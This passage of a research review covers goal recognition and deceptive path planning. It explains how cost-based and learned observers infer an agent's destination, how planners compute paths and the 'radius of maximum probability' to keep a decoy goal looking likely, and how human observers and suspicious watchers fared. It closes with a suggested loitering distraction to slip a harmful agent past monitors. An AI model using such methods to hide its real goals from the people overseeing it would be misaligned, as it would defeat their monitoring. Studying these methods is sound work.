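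The formula also has practical drawbacks. The rationality measure needs the observed route, so a guard who has seen someone only once cannot use it to detect wandering. A traveller who circles the shops and then walks briskly to a gate also keeps a low score for some time, and Masters and Sardina leave the question of how to restore confidence to future work. On a large map, the formula can instead be too confident, because β is 1 whenever the agent is on an optimal path, and in the Moving-AI tests that value tended to produce probabilities of 1 or 0. Measuring the map in centimetres instead of metres would also make the formula more confident, because it would enlarge the cost differences and leave β unchanged.

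The evidence for the formula consists of short proofs and three hand-drawn paths on a small grid. These show that its predictions become less certain when an agent wanders, whether the agent is drunk, deceptive or working with different costs. They do not show that its probabilities are accurate, for example that when the formula gives people a 60 per cent chance of heading for a gate, they go there about 60 per cent of the time.

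### Recognisers that learn how people move

Later researchers have used the cost differences as evidence but dropped the fixed rule that turns them into probabilities. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza, 2020) gives an example in which an agent starts in one direction, then turns back along a loop. The single-observation formula rates two goals near the beginning of the loop as most likely, although the whole route suggests that the agent is now heading for a different one. The 2010 formula and Vered and Kaminka's ratio make the same prediction, so the full list of sightings does not help if the formula reduces it to one total cost per goal.

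Duhamel and colleagues calculate how much each step reduces the remaining cost to each goal and feed these values into a neural network. The values for one goal add up to the single-observation difference with its sign reversed. Keeping them separate lets the network learn to give recent steps more weight than early ones. They tested this method on artificial maps and on the recorded paths of pedestrians in a crowded shopping street, using 391 of these paths for training and 98 for testing. They report better accuracy than either a cost-based recogniser or a neural network without the planner's costs.

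*Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* also avoids relying on a single sighting, which may be inaccurate. Its method averages the distance between all the observations and paths planned in advance. On StarCraft maps with a simulated wheeled robot, the calculations made during movement took less than a tenth of a second on average, compared with about 4,800 seconds for Vered and Kaminka's method with both shortcuts. The comparison does not include the single-observation formula, for which the planning could also be done in advance.

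*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) departs furthest from the cost-based approach by not assuming that the agent prefers efficient paths. In its example, a person has two equally short routes to a grocery and always takes the one through a park to the north. If this person sets off east, an efficient path to the grocery is still open, so a cost-based recogniser cannot distinguish the grocery from a workplace to the south-east. Anyone who knows the person's habits would choose the workplace. GRAIL learns such habits by training a separate model on recorded journeys to each goal, then picks the goal whose model best predicts the new observations.

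Elhadad and colleagues built a version of this problem on a 9-by-9 grid. With 20 to 40 per cent of a journey visible, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly, while a recogniser that learned efficient behaviour by trial and error performed at about chance. With six goals, 30 per cent of the journey visible and an agent that made pointless turns, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.84 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and the trial-and-error recogniser scored 0.57. With efficient agents and few goals, the trial-and-error recogniser was often slightly better.

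These tests did not include a cost-based formula like Masters and Sardina's, so they do not measure how much accuracy an airport would gain by switching from one to GRAIL. They do show that GRAIL needs recorded journeys to every candidate goal, with seven per goal for training on the small grid and 150 for a simulated robot arm. To add a newly opened gate, a cost-based recogniser needs only the gate's position on the map.

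## How deceptive paths are designed against this observer

If an observer ranks goals by likelihood, an agent who can compute the same ranking can look for places where its real goal does not rank first. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina used their recogniser in this way to plan deceptive paths. Their example is a convoy taking a VIP to one of five possible destinations, watched by an enemy who will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy needs a route that reaches its real destination but keeps another looking at least as likely for as long as possible.

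A heat map makes this practical, because it gives the convoy's planner the enemy's ranking for every location before the convoy sets off.

### What counts as deception

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is strictly more probable than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deception. They take two terms from a general theory of deception in war, magic and games. Simulation, or "showing the false", occurs when a false goal is more probable than the real one, and its size is the gap between the two probabilities. Dissimulation, or "hiding the real", occurs whenever the real goal fails to rank strictly first, so every deceptive step involves dissimulation and may also involve simulation. If the convoy simulates successfully, the assassin goes to the wrong place. If it only creates a tie, the assassin has to guess and may guess correctly.

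With equal priors, every path is deceptive at the start, where all the goals tie, and truthful at the end, where the observer sees the agent stop. The last deceptive point is the last location where the real goal does not rank strictly first. A path is strongly deceptive if the real goal never ranks strictly first before that point, and weakly deceptive if it does.

Counting steps is a poor way to judge how late this point comes. Suppose one path stops being deceptive after 312 steps, with 200 still to go, and another after 203 steps, with 10 to go. The second gets much closer to its goal before the observer can identify it. Masters and Sardina therefore measure the position of a location n by path completion:

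path completion = c(s,g) − c(n,g)

This is the single-observation cost difference with its sign reversed. An agent that keeps circling a false goal prolongs the deception without making progress.

### The radius of maximum probability

There is a limit to how close any path can come to its goal while remaining deceptive. To find it, take the real goal g and one rival g', and consider a point on a cheapest path between them at a cost of r from g. Its cost from g' is c(g,g') − r. The two goals tie where their single-observation differences are equal:

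r − c(s,g) = c(g,g') − r − c(s,g')

Solving for r gives the distance at which this rival draws level. With several rivals, the smallest such distance is the radius of maximum probability:

radius of g = the minimum over rivals g' of [c(g,g') + c(s,g) − c(s,g')] / 2

The derivation locates a tie at only one point, but the triangle inequality shows that g must lead everywhere inside the radius. Travelling from g to g' by way of any location n cannot cost less than the cheapest path between them, so c(n,g') is at least c(g,g') − c(n,g). Substituting this into the two cost differences gives:

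[c(n,g') − c(s,g')] − [c(n,g) − c(s,g)] ≥ 2(r − c(n,g))

If n is closer to g than r, the right-hand side is positive. The rival then has the higher cost difference and ranks below g.

This argument depends on a journey costing the same in both directions. Suppose a river forks, each branch has a landing 1 unit below the fork, and rowing from a landing back up to the fork costs 10. If a boat starts 4 units above the fork, each landing is 5 from the start and 11 from the other landing, so the formula gives a radius of 5.5. But the landings tie at the fork, which is only 1 unit from each. One-way streets can cause the same problem.

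On the map with goals R and L, where costs are symmetrical, the radius is (9 + 8 − 11)/2 = 3 for R and (9 + 11 − 8)/2 = 6 for L. An agent heading for R must therefore travel its last 3 units undisguised, and an agent heading for L its last 6. In both cases, the agent can make at most 5 units of progress before the observer permanently ranks its goal first. With only two goals, this limit is always the same for both. With more goals, the most useful rival is close to the real goal but far from the start.

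In their 2019 article, Masters and Sardina describe two extreme cases. If g lies on the lowest-cost path to g', its radius is zero, because an agent approaching g could always be going on to g'. If the start lies on the lowest-cost path between the two goals, each radius reaches back to the start, and the agent reveals its goal as soon as it heads toward it. Unequal priors enlarge or shrink a radius and can put the start inside it, so that one goal is more probable than the other before the agent moves.

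Outside the radius, a goal may or may not rank first. On the grid mentioned earlier, one goal has a radius of about 3.5, and it ranks first at a square 10 units away but not at one 4 units away. On a graph, there may be no location exactly where the tie should fall, so the formula gives a lower bound on the radius, and the goal may rank first over a slightly larger area.

A guard can use the radius too, because anyone who comes within a gate's radius is most probably heading for that gate, as long as the guard is right about how they choose their route. For an airport with five candidate gates, finding one gate's radius takes nine calls to the path-planner, and finding all five takes 15, which is few enough to repeat if the layout changes.

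### Four ways to build the path

The 2017 paper's strategies all aim for the location where the radius formula puts the tie, or the nearest usable location outside the radius. This target lies between the real goal and a decoy, the rival goal that produces the smallest radius.

The simplest strategy is to go to the decoy first and then turn towards the real goal. A person would realise that the decoy was false as soon as the agent reached it without stopping, but a cost-based program does not rank the real goal strictly first until the agent has passed the target.

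A strategy with a lower path cost is to go straight to the target and then on to the real goal, although the observer may rank the real goal first at some points on the way. Masters and Sardina tried to reduce this risk by raising the path-planner's cost estimates for locations closer to the real goal than to the decoy. Their final strategy removes every truthful location from the search for a path to the target. A path always remains, because the decoy-first path uses only deceptive locations up to the target.

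Masters and Sardina compared these strategies with an ordinary shortest path on 50 problems from two Moving-AI maps. They added three random goals to each problem, cut each path off at the radius and used the 2010 formula to check whether the real goal was more probable than every other goal at various points. The table gives the average cost of the whole path and the percentage of paths that were deceptive at each point.

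| Path | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78 | 40 | 32 | 12 |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Straight to the target | 245.2 | 92 | 76 | 72 | 74 |
| Target, with adjusted estimates | 245.6 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 70 |
| Target, avoiding truthful locations | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect scores are expected, because the planner built these paths from the same ranking that the observer used. Going to the decoy first raised the path cost by 74 per cent over the shortest path, while avoiding truthful locations added only 15 per cent. A path can therefore be fully deceptive without a long detour. Adjusting the estimates brought no clear benefit.

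Computing a path that avoids truthful locations took about 700 times as long as computing one straight to the target. Masters and Sardina attribute this to calculating the probabilities during the search, which a heat map prepared in advance would make unnecessary.

The table also shows that 40 per cent of ordinary shortest paths counted as deceptive halfway to the radius, though nobody had designed them to mislead. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, including Masters, reject this use of "deceptive" in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (2023). They argue that an observer who correctly believes the real goal is one of several possibilities has not been deceived. They call an action truthful if it begins an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, so no step on a shortest path is deceptive. Their definition also does not depend on any particular recogniser, which is useful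 to a planner who does not know how the observer reasons. The 2017 definition suits the convoy better, because a tie between possible goals may be enough to keep the assassin waiting.

### Testing the paths on people

The observer in these tests is naive, meaning that it infers goals from path costs and does not suspect deception. Masters and Sardina consider this assumption reasonable for a first or only encounter. Their later self-modulating formula might give some warning of a long detour to a decoy, but a path only 15 per cent longer than necessary would hardly lower the observer's confidence.

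Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, replaced the program with human observers. They compared their own planner with the decoy-first strategy, a shortest path, and an earlier method for robots that gradually bends a shortest path towards a decoy. Their planner assumes that the observer expects the agent to be roughly efficient and that the observer's beliefs again depend only on the start and the current location. It searches for the path that keeps a decoy looking as likely as possible compared with the real goal.

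In their first study, 320 people each saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of a path on a small grid with two goals and predicted where it was going. The decoy-first path and the new planner's path misled people significantly more than the other two, and people shown either one still predicted the wrong goal at the halfway point. The exact statistics need some caution because their degrees of freedom fit a study of 240 people and three methods, rather than 320 people and four methods.

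The second study had 240 participants and four goals. Savas and colleagues took the decoy-first strategy to mean visiting the false goal closest to the real one. On this map, that produced the same path as taking the shortest route, and their own planner was significantly more deceptive on all three measures. This is good reason to be careful about where decoys are placed, but it is weaker evidence against Masters and Sardina, whose formula chooses the false goal with the smallest radius, which is not always the closest. Neither study tested the strategy that avoids truthful locations.

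Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) went further in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* by warning people that the agent might be hiding its destination. Their agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how valuable each action is. One agent chose actions that kept several goals plausible and dropped a false goal once it no longer made sense. Another mixed progress towards its goal with deliberately irrational movement, using a measure based on Masters and Sardina's work on irrational agents.

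Against a naive recogniser, these agents mostly reduced the real goal's lead without putting a false goal ahead. Averaged along the path, the real goal's probability exceeded that of the most probable false goal by 0.24 for an honest agent, 0.16 for the ambiguous one and 0.01 for the most irrational one. However, the irrational agent sometimes travelled more than four times as far as necessary.

The 69 participants, who had all been warned, did worse than the naive program, even when the agent was honest. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. Early on, they tended to judge a false goal more likely than the honest agent's real one, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the participants expecting a decoy. The deceptive agents were still misleading people three-quarters of the way along, by which point the program had usually identified the goal. The study had no unwarned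 group, so its results don't separate the effect of the warning from the difficulty of comparing path lengths by eye.

### Observers who interfere, learn or grow suspicious

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who can place one obstacle on the map and chooses the position expected to hinder the agent most. The observer can do this without being sure of the agent's goal. Deception helps the agent only if it leads the observer to place a less harmful obstacle, so confusing the observer about two goals is pointless if the same obstacle is best against both.

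Suttle and colleagues used two small grids to test the planning methods of Savas and colleagues, which assume that the observer only watches. These methods mostly returned ordinary shortest paths on one grid, while on the other they often made detours towards goals that the observer could not obstruct. A planner that took the possible obstacles into account generally produced shorter journeys when the observer acted during a critical period, from steps 1 to 5 on one grid and 19 to 30 on the other. But one of the older methods did better towards the end of the second period, and results outside these periods were mixed. The study did not test Masters and Sardina's own strategies, but those also do not account for what the observer will do with its beliefs.

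If an agent keeps using a route that worked once, the observer may learn to recognise it. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network as the observer and first trained it on honest shortest paths. In each of 400 encounters, the network received about half of the agent's path and predicted which of five goals the agent would reach. It then learned from the full path and the real goal before the next encounter.

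Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent deceived this observer well at first, but it followed much the same path each time and gradually lost its advantage. Cao and colleagues' planner changed its paths after each encounter and adjusted its starting strategy every two encounters. It kept the predicted probability of the real goal lower than any other method did, though its paths were slightly longer. In a further test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer rated most likely. They caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the rate rose most slowly for Cao and colleagues' planner.

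Cao and colleagues still use the last deceptive point as a measure, but the radius no longer guarantees where it can fall. A network that has learned the agent's habits can recognise a goal from the shape of the route, even where the cost differences favour a decoy. After each journey, their planner also receives the probabilities the observer assigned to the goals, information a real convoy would rarely have.

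In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), observers could act without identifying an agent's destination. Thirty people watched videos of agents in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network, knowing that some agents might be trying to do harm. They could mark an agent as suspicious and then stop it, or declare it safe. The deceptive agents repeatedly went halfway to a dangerous goal and then turned off to a random location, until they reached the radius around the dangerous goal. Other agents either took paths that kept a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally likely, or went directly to the radius and loitered there.

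Deception delayed suspicion but seldom prevented it. Participants marked deceptive agents as suspicious after an average of 30 steps, compared with 16 for agents that went straight to a dangerous goal. They eventually marked 88 per cent of the deceptive agents and 92 per cent of the direct ones, and stopped 79 and 81 per cent respectively. They marked only 23 per cent of agents heading straight for a safe goal.

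Participants suspected loitering agents the longest, for about eight actions before stopping them, compared with about four for deceptive agents. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could exploit this by having one agent loiter as a distraction while another goes to the real goal.
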